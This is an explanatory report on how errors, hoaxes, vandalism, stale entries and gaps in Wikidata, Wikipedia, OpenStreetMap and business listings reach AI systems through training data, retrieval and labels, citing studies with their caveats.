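# Crowdsourced Structured Data as a Source of AI Errors

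## What crowdsourced structured data is and how AI systems use it

On August 12, 2026, Google Search showed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as dead. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri et al., 2026) attributed the error to a vandal's short-lived edit of his Wikipedia article.

Crowdsourced structured data is information that members of the public enter into fixed fields, such as a date of birth, a road surface, a closing time or a star rating. A dataset that the public can edit or add to like this is a crowd source, and one item of data in it is an entry. Fixed fields make entries useful to software because a program can read a birth date from the field with that name, without having to interpret sentences as it would in an essay. But a program that reads only the field can easily miss the entry's quality signals, meaning whatever shows how far to trust it, such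 as its cited source, date, edit history or number of contributors.

### What the entries look like

Wikidata, which the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012 as a sister project to Wikipedia, is a knowledge graph: a database of entities and the relations between them. Its basic entry is the statement, which consists of an item, a property and a value. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use the marriage of the actor George C. Scott as an example. The item is Scott, the property is "spouse" and the value is Colleen Dewhurst. The couple married in 1960 and divorced in 1965, and editors record such dates in qualifiers, which are extra property-value pairs that give a statement its context:

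(George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) [start time: 1960, end time: 1965]

Some qualifiers only add detail, but others limit when or where a statement holds, or mark it as uncertain. Deleting one of these changes the statement's meaning. For example, without its dates, the Scott entry no longer shows that the marriage ended.

A statement can also have references, which name its sources, and it always has a rank, which is "normal" by default. Editors choose "preferred" for the most current or best-supported value and "deprecated" for a value known to be wrong. A Wikidata help page gives the claim that the Earth is the center of the universe as an example of a deprecated statement. Queries skip deprecated statements unless the user asks for them, but Wikidata keeps them because it is a record of what sources say. Lecture slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, quote the design requirement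 for Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata: "Wikibase will not be about the truth, but about statements and their references". In the slides' example, the database records that the writer Douglas Adams lived in London up to a certain date according to Wikipedia, not simply that he lived there.

That reference is weak. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026), a method for measuring how well developed Wikidata's items are, excludes references that only record an import from another Wikimedia project, because they violate Wikidata's sourcing policy.

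Anyone can create an item. University of Edinburgh guidance for new editors says that statements should have references, but the software accepts statements without them. The software checks the type of a value, so "official website" takes only a web address. Breaking a rule about content, such as one capital per country, produces a warning that the editor may ignore. Most checking happens after publication, when volunteers and bots go through recent changes and undo ("revert") the bad ones with another edit. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of edits at 300 to 1,100 a minute.

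By October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million items and other entities, but this total overstates its coverage of the things people ask about. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1.62 billion statements in January 2025, of which 303 million record that one work cites another and 0.8 million name a spouse. About 20% of the statements (332 million) had at least one qualifier, but nearly two thirds of those (213 million) are author credits numbered by position in the author list, or measurements of a star's brightness labeled with the filter used. These qualifiers don't help anyone judge whether a fact about a person or a company is still true.

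OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers draw and label. It consists of nodes (single points), ways (lines and outlines that connect nodes) and relations (groups of objects). Mappers describe an object with tags, each made up of a key and a value. For example, a street might have the tags highway=residential, name=Mill Lane, surface=asphalt and maxspeed=30. Whenever someone edits the street's entry, the database saves a new numbered version with the time and the mapper's account name. If version 1 has surface=gravel and version 4 has surface=asphalt, the history shows when a mapper recorded the new surface, which may be later than when the road was paved.

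Ackland and Basiri point out in *From Missingness to Motivation* that every OpenStreetMap contributor has equal editing rights. Editing programs warn of some mistakes before upload, but nobody has to approve a change before it goes live. On November 29, 2026, OpenStreetMap's statistics service, taginfo (2026), counted 12.28 billion objects and 4.03 billion tags. Most of the objects are untagged points, called nodes, that give roads and walls their shape; only 2.7% of the 11 billion nodes have a tag of their own. The number of contributors is less certain. Ackland and Basiri put it at over ten million, but the mapper MarcoR, in *MarcoR's Diary*, says ten million is the number of registered users and suspects that it rises and falls as administrators ban spam accounts.

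A Wikipedia infobox is the panel beside an article that lists key facts about its subject. The infobox for Denny Vrandečić, a computer scientist who co-developed Wikidata, has fields for his birth, education, workplaces, thesis and doctoral advisor. It gives his date of birth without a warning, but the article's opening sentence marks the same date "citation needed". A program that copies only the infobox gets the date without the warning. Some infoboxes take their values from Wikidata, so one bad statement there can appear in articles in many languages.

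Wikipedia had more than 67 million articles in 300 languages in October 2026, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Pew Research Center (2026) describes its editors as largely volunteers. Anyone can edit most articles, and changes to the English edition usually appear immediately. Bot operators must disclose their bots and get approval from community editors. Administrators can semi-protect a page that attracts vandals, which on the English edition blocks edits from accounts that are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, from the news site tbreak, cites the Wikimedia Foundation as saying that most vandalism gets attention within ten minutes.

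Companies own the business listings on services such as Google Maps and Yelp. A café's listing might show a rating of 4.4 stars, 212 reviews and opening hours of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The review count helps indicate how reliable the rating is. One new one-star review would leave this café at 4.4, but would pull a café with the same rating from only five reviews down to 3.8. The hours may come from the café's owner, a customer who suggested a correction or the company that runs the service. Customers write the reviews, which the café's owner can answer but not rewrite. The companies screen submissions with software and act on complaints. Unlike Wikidata, OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia, they do not publish the full edit history of each entry or let outsiders download the whole database, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own figures for the size of these services.

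### Four kinds of error

Suppose the café closes at six, but its listing says eight. If a customer mistyped the hour, the error is an honest mistake. If the café did close at eight when the customer entered it, and the owner has since shortened the hours, the listing has a stale entry, one that was once true and that nobody has updated. A competitor who marks the café as permanently closed has committed vandalism, an edit made to damage or falsify the source. If nobody has recorded whether a wheelchair user can get through the door, the listing has an omission.

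Mistakes and vandalism both start with a bad edit, which other people can find and revert. A stale entry has no bad edit behind it, because it became wrong when the world changed. Its history looks clean, and its reference may be sound. Honest mistakes can also enter in bulk. In 2008, for example, mappers loaded a US government road dataset into OpenStreetMap, and critics objected to its quality.

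A plausible false date looks the same whether it was a mistake or vandalism, so any count of vandalism rests partly on judgments about editors' intentions. Cortés and colleagues name real-world changes, quality fixes, vandalism and disagreements between editors as reasons for Wikidata edits. Their tool extracts each change from the edit history, with the old value, the new value, the editor and any comment the editor left, but researchers still have to infer the motive.

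A missing entry misleads when a person or program reads it as "no". As a safeguard, Wikidata allows a claim to have "no value" or "unknown value" in place of an ordinary value, according to its glossary. An item with "child: no value" records that the person has no children, while an item with no statement about children doesn't show whether the person has any. In OpenStreetMap, wheelchair=no is a mapper's report, while a missing wheelchair tag means only that no report exists. Even if every café returned by a program's search for wheelchair=yes is accessible, a reader can wrongly conclude that all the others are not.

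Ackland and Basiri argue that OpenStreetMap's gaps are "missing not at random", a statistical term for data whose chance of being absent depends on what the data describe. Volunteers tend to map what they know, and most of them live in Europe or North America, so a feature's location affects whether it is mapped. This distorts comparisons between places, because the gaps don't shrink every count by the same proportion. Suppose two towns each have 100 cafés, 50 of them accessible. Mappers have recorded accessibility for 80% of the cafés in one town and 10% in the other, without favoring either kind of café. A program that treats a missing tag as "no" will find 40 accessible cafés in the first town and 5 in the second, even though both towns have the same number.

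Wikidata's items are uneven too. Nwachukwu and colleagues distinguish completeness (whether an item has the expected properties) from richness (how specific, well-referenced and well-connected it is). Part of their measure gives more weight to unusual values. A value shared by half the items that have the property counts for one bit of information, and a value shared by one in 1,024 counts for ten, before weighting for how commonly the group uses that property. In their comparison of oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian items were thin stubs, and none of the French ones were. They caution that such gaps also reflect which outside sources exist and how each field models its data, so the figure is not a direct measure of editors' bias. It also leaves out paintings that have no Wikidata item at all.

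### Three routes into AI systems

A language model is a very large set of numbers that gets its abilities through training, in which a program repeatedly gives the model pieces of text, has it predict what comes next and adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. Pew Research Center notes that Wikipedia is part of the text used for training. Developers generally work from a snapshot, a copy of the crowd source at one moment. Cortés and colleagues explain that Wikidata's JSON and RDF downloads contain only the latest state of each page, and that only the much larger XML files contain every past revision. A developer who takes a JSON file therefore gets the references, qualifiers and ranks but no edit history. The model does not use the snapshot after training ends, so if volunteers correct an entry the next day, the model's numbers stay the same until someone trains it on newer data.

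In retrieval, an AI system looks up outside data while answering a question. It turns the question into a search or database query, adds the results to the model's input as text, and has the model write an answer from both. Corrections and vandalism can therefore reach users without any new training, and how quickly they do depends on whether the system queries the live site or a stored copy. Search engines also display facts directly from a knowledge graph, without using a language model; Google's graph draws on Wikipedia among many other sources. Lookups by AI systems are now a large part of the load on crowdsourced sites. Greig reports that agents run by OpenAI (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) crawled millions of Wikimedia pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026.

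Developers also use entries as labels, which are the answers a model is trained to give, and as answer keys for testing it. For instance, they can train a model to find houses in satellite images by pairing the images with building outlines from OpenStreetMap. Where volunteers have not mapped a village, its roofs are labeled as something other than houses, and the model learns from those wrong labels. Ackland and Basiri warn that such biases are much harder to detect and correct inside a trained model than on the map, where the gaps are visible. A test might also take its answer to "Who was George C. Scott's wife in 1963?" from Wikidata. If that statement were wrong, the test would penalize a correct answer and reward a model that had learned the same error in training.

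## Errors, hoaxes and vandalism in Wikipedia and Wikidata

In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, from December 2005, the journal *Nature* gave experts pairs of articles on the same scientific topic, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. It received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as a misreading of an important concept. They also found 162 smaller factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article.

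Britannica published a rebuttal in March 2006 and asked for a retraction. It argued that many of the alleged errors were not errors, and that *Nature* had sent some reviewers excerpts or rearranged text instead of complete Britannica articles. *Nature* refused and defended the comparison as fair. Even if the counts are accurate, they don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct statements. They also mix omissions with falsehoods and cover a few dozen science articles as they stood two decades ago.

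### Facts that clash with other articles

A more recent method compares Wikipedia with itself, so it needs no outside expert. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from a snapshot of the English edition dated November 1, 2024. Each was a short statement that a reader could check on its own. A program built on a language model searched the rest of the snapshot, including tables and infoboxes, for anything that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and people who read the evidence confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent.

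Contradictory facts make up 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole English edition, that interval corresponds to 38 million to 122 million facts. The researchers treat the result as a lower bound because their program may have missed some contradictions.

Many of the contradictions are mundane. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his birth date as February 27, 1902, which means he turned 34 that year. A table of the dukes of Châtellerault dated the title to 1492, but François de Bourbon-Montpensier received it in 1515. He was born in 1492, so an editor may have entered his birth year by mistake.

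Semnani and colleagues also collected a larger set of 331 confirmed contradictions from the 50,000 "vital" articles that volunteers prioritize for improvement. In 55% of them, the passages disagreed about a number. In 23%, the two numbers were only one unit apart, and often they were years. Infoboxes and Wikidata statements contain many such values. A reader or program that sees only one of two conflicting years, such as 1871 and 1872, has no sign that it might be wrong.

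The 3.3% figure measures contradictions, so it could be too high or too low as an estimate of false facts. When two passages clash, one of them is often right, and the random sample may have included that one. In about a tenth of the 331 cases, the passages used different definitions, so both could be defensible. But the method misses a wrong fact that appears in only one article, such as a minor footballer's birth date that no other article mentions. It also misses a mistake that editors have copied into several articles.

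Human review mattered because people rejected nearly half of what the program flagged. Rejected cases in the larger collection show how easily a mismatch can mislead. One article put New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and another put it at $1.70, a difference that might be due to rounding. In another case, the Jonathan Browning born in 1859 was the son of the gunsmith Jonathan Browning, who was born in 1805.

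The paper describes 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics as inconsistency rates and singles out mathematics as low, but 5.6% is well above the overall figure of 3.3%. The numbers look more like each subject's share of the contradictions, in which case history's high figure could partly reflect how much history Wikipedia contains. The study covers only English, and its result may not carry over to smaller editions, which have fewer people to notice mistakes and in some cases take much of their text from machine translation.

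### How long hoaxes last

Hoax articles let researchers measure how long false material survives, because there is a record of when each one appeared and when someone caught it. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. These articles described invented people, events or things, and the community deleted them after an editor flagged them as hoaxes.

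New articles go through "patrol", in which trusted editors approve each one or flag it as suspicious. Patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured the time from a hoax's patrol until someone flagged it. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, which in practice means during patrol itself. The share flagged rose only to 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year.

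The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep lasting. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. This is probably because patrol is the only time someone sets out to check the whole article. After that, discovery depends on a reader who happens to know enough to be suspicious.

Some long-lived Wikipedia hoaxes fooled careful people. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status, a mark of quality, to a page about the "Bicholim conflict", which kept it for about five years until someone exposed the hoax in 2012. "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal Australian god, appeared as a real deity in at least one nonfiction book.

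Kumar and colleagues compared the 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day with hoaxes that patrollers caught and with legitimate articles. They matched the groups by creation date so that changes in Wikipedia's practices over time would not distort the comparison.

| | Legitimate articles | Lasting hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
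| Average share of plain text | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Median links to other articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Other articles already mentioned the title | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author's account was under an hour old | about 3% | 25% | 60% |

The lasting hoaxes resembled real articles more closely than the failed ones did, except in length. The share of plain text measures formatting, because the rest of an article is code for links, footnotes, images and infoboxes. An infobox full of made-up values therefore helps an invented subject look real. Poor formatting, in turn, made true articles look like hoaxes. Those that editors wrongly flagged averaged 81% plain text and had a median of three links.

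Some hoaxers seem to have planted mentions of their subjects in other articles before creating the hoaxes. For 24% of the lasting hoaxes, the first mention in another article appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% of legitimate articles. People who were not logged in wrote 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for legitimate articles. The researchers suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers, but can't prove it from the records.

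Readers often failed to spot hoaxes. When Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a real article and told them not to search the web, participants picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the relationship was weak, and 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. Most drew little traffic, with a median of three views a day among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week.

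These survival times include only hoaxes that somebody caught before the study ended, so the real tail is longer than the measured one. The study also leaves out single false facts in otherwise sound articles, because Wikipedia has no way to tag individual facts as false. The most famous example is the claim that the American journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations, which stayed in his article for about four months in 2005. The Wikimedia Foundation's statement that most vandalism gets attention within ten minutes may well be true of crude edits, but it is weak evidence of how quickly editors catch a plausible wrong date.

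Wikipedia can contain many errors at the moment someone reads or copies it, even if obvious vandalism is removed quickly. The average number of errors present at any time equals the number added each day multiplied by the average number of days they last. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 crude edits a day that last ten minutes each would leave about seven visible at once, while ten subtle errors a day that last a year each would leave 3,650.

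### Vandalism in Wikidata

Rollbacks in Wikidata's edit history are a convenient but imperfect sign of vandalism. Rollback is a one-click tool that undoes the last editor's consecutive changes to an item. About 200 administrators and other trusted users had access to it, and Wikidata's guidance reserves it for vandalism and test edits. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) counted 103,205 rolled-back edits among the 24 million people made by hand up to November 2014, or 0.4%. A reviewer read 1,000 of the rolled-back edits and judged 86% to be vandalism.

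Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017) later extended their count to June 2016 in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, reporting 198,147 rolled-back edits out of 82 million, or 0.24%. Both counts exclude edits by bots, which made up 85% of all edits in the earlier data. Including bot edits would make the percentage much smaller without making any entry more reliable.

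Heindorf and colleagues contrast their figure of about 0.2% for Wikidata with 7% for Wikipedia, but the two numbers come from different methods. The 7% comes from paid workers who read samples of Wikipedia edits and judged each one. The Wikidata figure includes only edits that a trusted user noticed and rolled back.

The reviewer in the 2015 study also checked for vandalism that rollback misses, reading 1,000 edits that had raised no alarm. Closer analysis confirmed 11 of them as vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues therefore estimate that about 1% of the edits they had labeled as clean were vandalism, which would be some 800,000 edits, or four times the number of rollbacks. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 11 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 2%, but even the low end is higher than the rollback rate. A fairer figure to compare with Wikipedia's 7% would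 therefore be about 1% or 2%. Many of the missed edits may no longer be live, because a later editor can correct a value without noticing that a vandal put it there.

Vandals hit some fields more than others. An item's page starts with its label (its name), a short description and any aliases, followed by the statements and the links to Wikipedia articles. In the data up to 2016, trusted users rolled back 0.60% of edits to the text at the top and 0.15% of edits to the material below. The top is an easier target because visitors see it first and the software accepts any text there. Vandalism of these fields dropped around April 2015, when a redesign made it less obvious how to edit them.

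Statements and Wikipedia links still accounted for 92,000 of the 198,000 cases because they receive many more edits. A false value in a statement is also harder to spot than an obscenity in a description, because the software only accepts values in the right format. Damage to a label can also spread, since programs show the label wherever another statement refers to the item.

Famous items were vandalized repeatedly, but they account for little of the total. The 2015 study counted 63,455 cases of vandalism, each a run of consecutive edits by the same person. The most frequent target, the item for the soccer player Cristiano Ronaldo, accounted for 47 of them. In 70% of cases, the item had no other vandalism in its history, so watching a list of celebrities would miss most vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues also found that places made up only 8% of the 1,000 most vandalized items but 31% of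 the 1,000 most edited ones.

People without an account made 86% of the vandalizing edits, but most of their edits were not vandalism. Trusted users rolled back only about 12% of all edits made without an account.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) examined edits that people made through Wikidata's own interface between September 2021 and September 2023. The researchers treated reverts as a sign of vandalism, after excluding self-reverts and edit wars. In their data, editors had reverted 11% of the edits that added something, 29% of those that changed an existing value and 35% of those that removed one. These rates are much higher than those for Wikidata as a whole, because the researchers kept every reverted edit but only a sample of the others, though the differences between kinds of edit are still informative. Changes to existing values include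 some of the best-known pranks. In 2017, for example, a vandal replaced Bulgaria's national anthem with the pop song "Despacito".

Edits to items about people had a revert rate 46% higher than edits to other items. Vandalism in non-English text stayed up more than twice as long as vandalism in English, probably because fewer of the volunteers who check recent changes can read other languages. A user who asks for an item's description in a less common language may therefore see a vandal's version long after editors would have removed its English equivalent.

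### What a rule violation shows

Counts of vandalism depend on people noticing it, but software can also search Wikidata for statements that break the community's own rules. These rules are called property constraints, and there are more than 30 types. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) uses the soccer player Lionel Messi as an example. Wikidata gives his place of birth as Rosario, and the rule for "place of birth" requires the value to be a location. The statement passes because Rosario's item describes it as a big city, and Wikidata's class hierarchy connects "big city" to "city" and then to "geographic location".

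In simplified form, a statement p(s, v), with property p, subject s and value v, breaks this kind of rule when

v belongs to none of the classes that p allows for its values.

The condition doesn't include the subject s, so the software checks that Rosario is a place, but not that Messi was born there. It would flag the statement if a vandal replaced Rosario with "chemistry", but not if the vandal chose Buenos Aires, which is also a city. Another rule might require a birth date to be a real calendar date, but it couldn't tell the correct day from the day after. Constraints can catch impossible values, but they miss the plausible mistakes that make up many of Wikipedia's contradictions.

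A rule can also flag a true statement. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million violations of type constraints, the rules about what kinds of things a property can connect, but says that many of the flagged statements are valid. One records the film *The Mask* as the "notable work" of Max, a dog who appeared in it. The property accepted humans and animal actors as subjects, among others, but Max's item had the broader type "individual animal", so the software flagged the statement. The violations amount to less than 0.4% of Wikidata's statements, but neither figure can serve as an error rate because both include valid statements.

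Some constraints detect missing information, so the statement they flag may be correct. A "symmetric" constraint, for example, is meant for properties such as "spouse" that should hold in both directions. If George C. Scott's item names Colleen Dewhurst as his spouse but her item doesn't name him, the check flags the statement on Scott's item, although what's missing is the matching statement on Dewhurst's.

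The checks also rely on the class hierarchy, which volunteers edit too. Peng and colleagues found that, in May 2026, a chain of links ran from "film" up to the class "condition". A film would therefore pass a rule that asked for a condition. When a taxonomy has such links, passing a type check is weak evidence that a value is even the right kind of thing.

Editors can clear a violation by correcting the statement, changing the rule or changing the hierarchy. Ferranti and colleagues point out that a single change to a rule or the hierarchy can resolve many violations at once. If editors allowed individual animals to have notable works, Max's statement would stop being a violation without being edited. Fewer violations can therefore mean better rules, more accurate statements or both.

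### Missing qualifiers and references

Even a true statement can mislead if it lacks context. In *Can you trust Wikidata?*, Santos, Schwabe and Lifschitz examined how Wikidata represents conflicting claims and where its content may be incomplete. They found that 0.24% of statements, more than a million, lacked at least one qualifier required by Wikidata's rules, according to Adam and Kliegr (2024) in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*.

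This figure concerns properties that have several values for the same item, such as a person's awards. The percentage probably refers to that group alone, because 0.24% of all 1.5 billion statements would be about 3.6 million. Qualifiers tend to matter most for these statements. If an item lists three employers without dates, a program can't tell which one is current.

The 0.24% also includes only statements that break a rule. If the community has not made a date mandatory, a statement without one breaks no rule, even if a reader needs the date. The number of facts with missing context could therefore be much larger than a million.

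References can also be missing. Wikidata's rules require a source for some properties, but when Adam and Kliegr queried the item for Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and president, they found 53 statements that lacked a required reference. Several recorded awards, including the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. A web page about the prize confirmed that Havel had won it, so the statement was correct despite the missing reference. But a user had to search for that evidence, and a program that reads only Wikidata could not provide it.

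One well-known person's item can't establish how common the problem is. Counting missing references would understate it, because some existing references record only an import from Wikipedia. Such references can make the sourcing circular. If Wikidata imports a date from a Wikipedia article and an infobox in another language edition then displays the date from Wikidata, the date appears in three places that all depend on one edit. Searching for contradictions would not reveal an error, because the copies agree.

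### Why Wikidata has no overall error rate

No study has measured an overall error rate for Wikidata. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) noted that there was "little understanding of the quality of the knowledge" it contained. To learn more from the community's own corrections, the study compared 311 weekly snapshots from October 2014 to January 2021. It found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not put back, and another 10 million with the rank "deprecated". Wikidata had 1.15 billion statements in total in December 2020.

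Adding these numbers together would not give a count of errors. An editor who changes "Pamela C Rasmussen" to "Pamela C. Rasmussen" removes one value and adds another, though the first was not really false. Shenoy and colleagues therefore tried to separate small changes from substantial ones. Deprecated statements include some that were once accepted, such as the classification of Pluto as a planet. A record of corrections also omits mistakes that nobody has corrected, so a neglected part of Wikidata might look better by this measure than a part that editors are actively correcting.

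Measuring Wikidata's actual error rate would require people to check a random sample of statements against reliable outside sources. The 700-fact study of Wikipedia suggests that this would be slow but feasible. The result might still be of little use to someone who wants to know about people or companies, because bulk imports from other databases would largely determine it. By Falquet and Aljalbout's counts, a random sample of 700 statements would include about 130 that record one work citing another and probably none that name a spouse, since only about one statement in 2,000 does.

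The rate would also mix facts that stay fixed, such as a birthplace, with facts that can become outdated, such as the name of a company's chief executive. A separate estimate for each property, with the date of the check, would be more useful than one overall percentage. At least one audit of Wikidata answers has assessed each property separately.

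## Errors and vandalism in OpenStreetMap

People can go and look at most of what OpenStreetMap records, so the map is easier to check than an encyclopedia. A check can cover position, completeness, tag correctness and freshness, and the map does much better on some of these than on others. For a café, position is the distance between its point on the map and the real building, and completeness is the share of the town's cafés that the map shows. Tag correctness is whether the mapper entered the right name, hours and other details, and freshness is whether those details are still right.

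Researchers can measure position and completeness by comparing OpenStreetMap with an official map or a satellite image. Neither normally shows when a café closes, so a proper test of the tags requires someone to walk the streets and record what is there. Because this can take months, many studies use the edit history instead and assume that an entry with more versions and more contributors is more likely to be right.

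The errors a study finds can also depend on which map it uses as the reference. *Choose your own adventure* (2026) compared four datasets of parks in Portland and Buffalo. Before manual validation, OpenStreetMap showed 100 square kilometers of park in the two cities, and SafeGraph, a commercial dataset, showed 35. At least 65 square kilometers of OpenStreetMap's parkland was therefore absent from SafeGraph. That area would count as false parks in OpenStreetMap if SafeGraph were the reference, or as gaps in SafeGraph if OpenStreetMap were.

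### Roads

OpenStreetMap's positions were accurate from early on. *How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (Haklay, 2010) compared its data for London and England with data from the Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency. On average, the positions differed by about 6 meters, and about 80% of motorway objects overlapped. But in OpenStreetMap's first four years, volunteers captured only about 29% of England's area, and about 24% of that consisted of lines without a complete set of attributes.

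Roads in OpenStreetMap can be accurately placed but poorly tagged because volunteers can map places they don't know. A volunteer in Berlin can trace a road in Bolivia from an aerial image and place it within a few meters. The image doesn't show the road's name or speed limit, so the volunteer has to omit those tags and may have to use a generic one such as highway=road, which means a road of unknown type. Someone who knows the place has to add the rest. *OSM+* (2025), a dataset that repackages OpenStreetMap for machine-learning experiments, inherits these gaps, so it may lack minor roads or have only generic labels in regions with few active mappers.

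No official map of the world's roads existed to check OpenStreetMap against, so Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017), in *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, used satellite images. They drew 45 random points in each country, laid OpenStreetMap's streets over an image of each spot and counted the stretches of street between intersections that mappers had missed. In their example from Kuwait City, 2 of 300 stretches were missing, so the map there was 99% complete. They then used a statistical model that drew on similar countries to make each country's estimate more stable. They estimated that the world map was 83% complete in January 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 84%.

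They checked this with a second method that needs only the edit history. The total length of mapped road in a country grows quickly at first and levels off as mappers run out of roads to add, so the length at which it levels off is an estimate of the real total. This method gave 87%. It can go wrong when mappers lose interest for a while, because the total levels off then too.

Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball's model estimated that OpenStreetMap included more than 95% of roads in 77 of the 185 countries that both of their methods covered. Their combined estimate was below a third in China, Egypt and Pakistan. These figures are almost eleven years old and measure only whether roads are on the map, not whether their names, speed limits or positions are correct.

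Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball expected dense cities to be well mapped because they have many potential mappers, but the emptiest areas were well mapped too, perhaps because roads between cities are easy to trace from satellite images. Small towns and villages had the most gaps. *Mapping roadless areas in regions with contrasting human footprint* instead found the worst gaps where people had left the least mark on the land. Adding the roads missing from OpenStreetMap shrank the area that had looked roadless by 27% in one region and 28% in the other. The two results may be compatible, because Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball ignored points where nobody lives and did not count unpaved tracks, so their sample would have missed much of the wilderness.

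### Buildings, wealth and volunteers

Building coverage is far less even than road coverage. Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, studied 13,189 urban centers that hold about half the world's population. They trained a model on places with official or commercial building data to predict the total building area in each square kilometer from satellite land cover, population, nighttime lights, road density and the region's level of development. They defined completeness as the building area in OpenStreetMap divided by the predicted area.

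As of January 2023, OpenStreetMap had 24% of the buildings in the average urban center. In 9,163 centers, home to 48% of the urban population in the study, it had less than a fifth. The average was 71% in Europe and Central Asia, 64% in North America, 30% in sub-Saharan Africa and 9% in South Asia.

Wealth accounts for only part of this. Herfort and colleagues also grouped the centers by their region's score on a human development index, which combines income, education and health:

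| Human development | Average building completeness | Share of map data from organized humanitarian mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59% | 2% |
| High | 17% | 16% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Low | 28% | 52% |

The least developed regions are ahead of the two middle groups because humanitarian organizations recruit volunteers, often from another continent, to trace buildings there. Road mapping shows a similar effect. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball found no strong independent effect of income on road completeness, and Haiti and Nepal stood out because mappers had responded to disasters there. Laws also affect coverage. China restricts private surveying, and its cities have nearly no mapped buildings.

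Contributors' hobbies also affect what gets mapped. Mountain regions now have high-quality coverage thanks to hikers and climbers, according to *A Multi-Dimensional Score for Detecting Lesser-Known Points of Interest in Mountain Regions* (2026). Ackland and Basiri report that contributors are disproportionately male and highly educated, so their knowledge and interests may affect what is missing even in a well-mapped city.

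A citywide average for map completeness can hide large gaps. In Las Vegas, Herfort and colleagues found nearly every building mapped in a few neighborhoods and almost none in large areas. In Abidjan, Ivory Coast, whole neighborhoods were missing next to fully mapped blocks. A developer who trains an image model on labels from such a city needs to know which blocks the mappers finished.

The estimates depend on the model, which had no training data from China, and they don't cover the countryside. Some of the reference data came from Microsoft software that detects buildings in images but misses some. If this led the model to predict too little building area, the true completeness is lower than the published figures. Combining sources improves coverage in many places, but *From Footprints to Functions* added building outlines from Google and Microsoft to OpenStreetMap's, and the combined dataset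 was still nearly empty in China, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Shops, opening hours and closed businesses

Shops and cafés change faster than roads, and satellite images are little help with them. For *When Metadata Isn't Enough*, Kašík (2025) and his team walked more than 1,000 kilometers through Brno, in the Czech Republic, to record a few thousand real objects. They covered the ten types that mappers had most often added as points in the city, including restaurants, cafés, pubs, benches, post boxes and waste baskets.

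Position was again the strong point, with average errors of 2.6 to 4.0 meters depending on the kind of object. Completeness was poor, as the team could match only 35% of the objects on the street to objects on the map. Benches and waste baskets lowered that figure, so it can't be applied to Brno's restaurants alone.

When an object was on the map, its tags were mostly right. Several yes-or-no tags were correct in every case the team checked. The worst problems were in tags where mappers type free text, such as opening_hours. Free-text tags are also hard to grade by machine because different text can mean the same thing. For example, "Mo-Fr 08:00-18:00" and "Mo,Tu,We,Th,Fr 08:00-18:00" give the same opening hours.

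The team also tested whether edit history indicates accuracy, as studies that rely on it assume. It compared the correctness of tags with the number of contributors, the number of versions and the days since the last edit, and mostly found no statistically significant relationship. The study covered only one city, and most tags were correct, so there were too few errors to detect a weak relationship easily. Still, the Brno results give developers no good evidence that entries with many contributors are more accurate.

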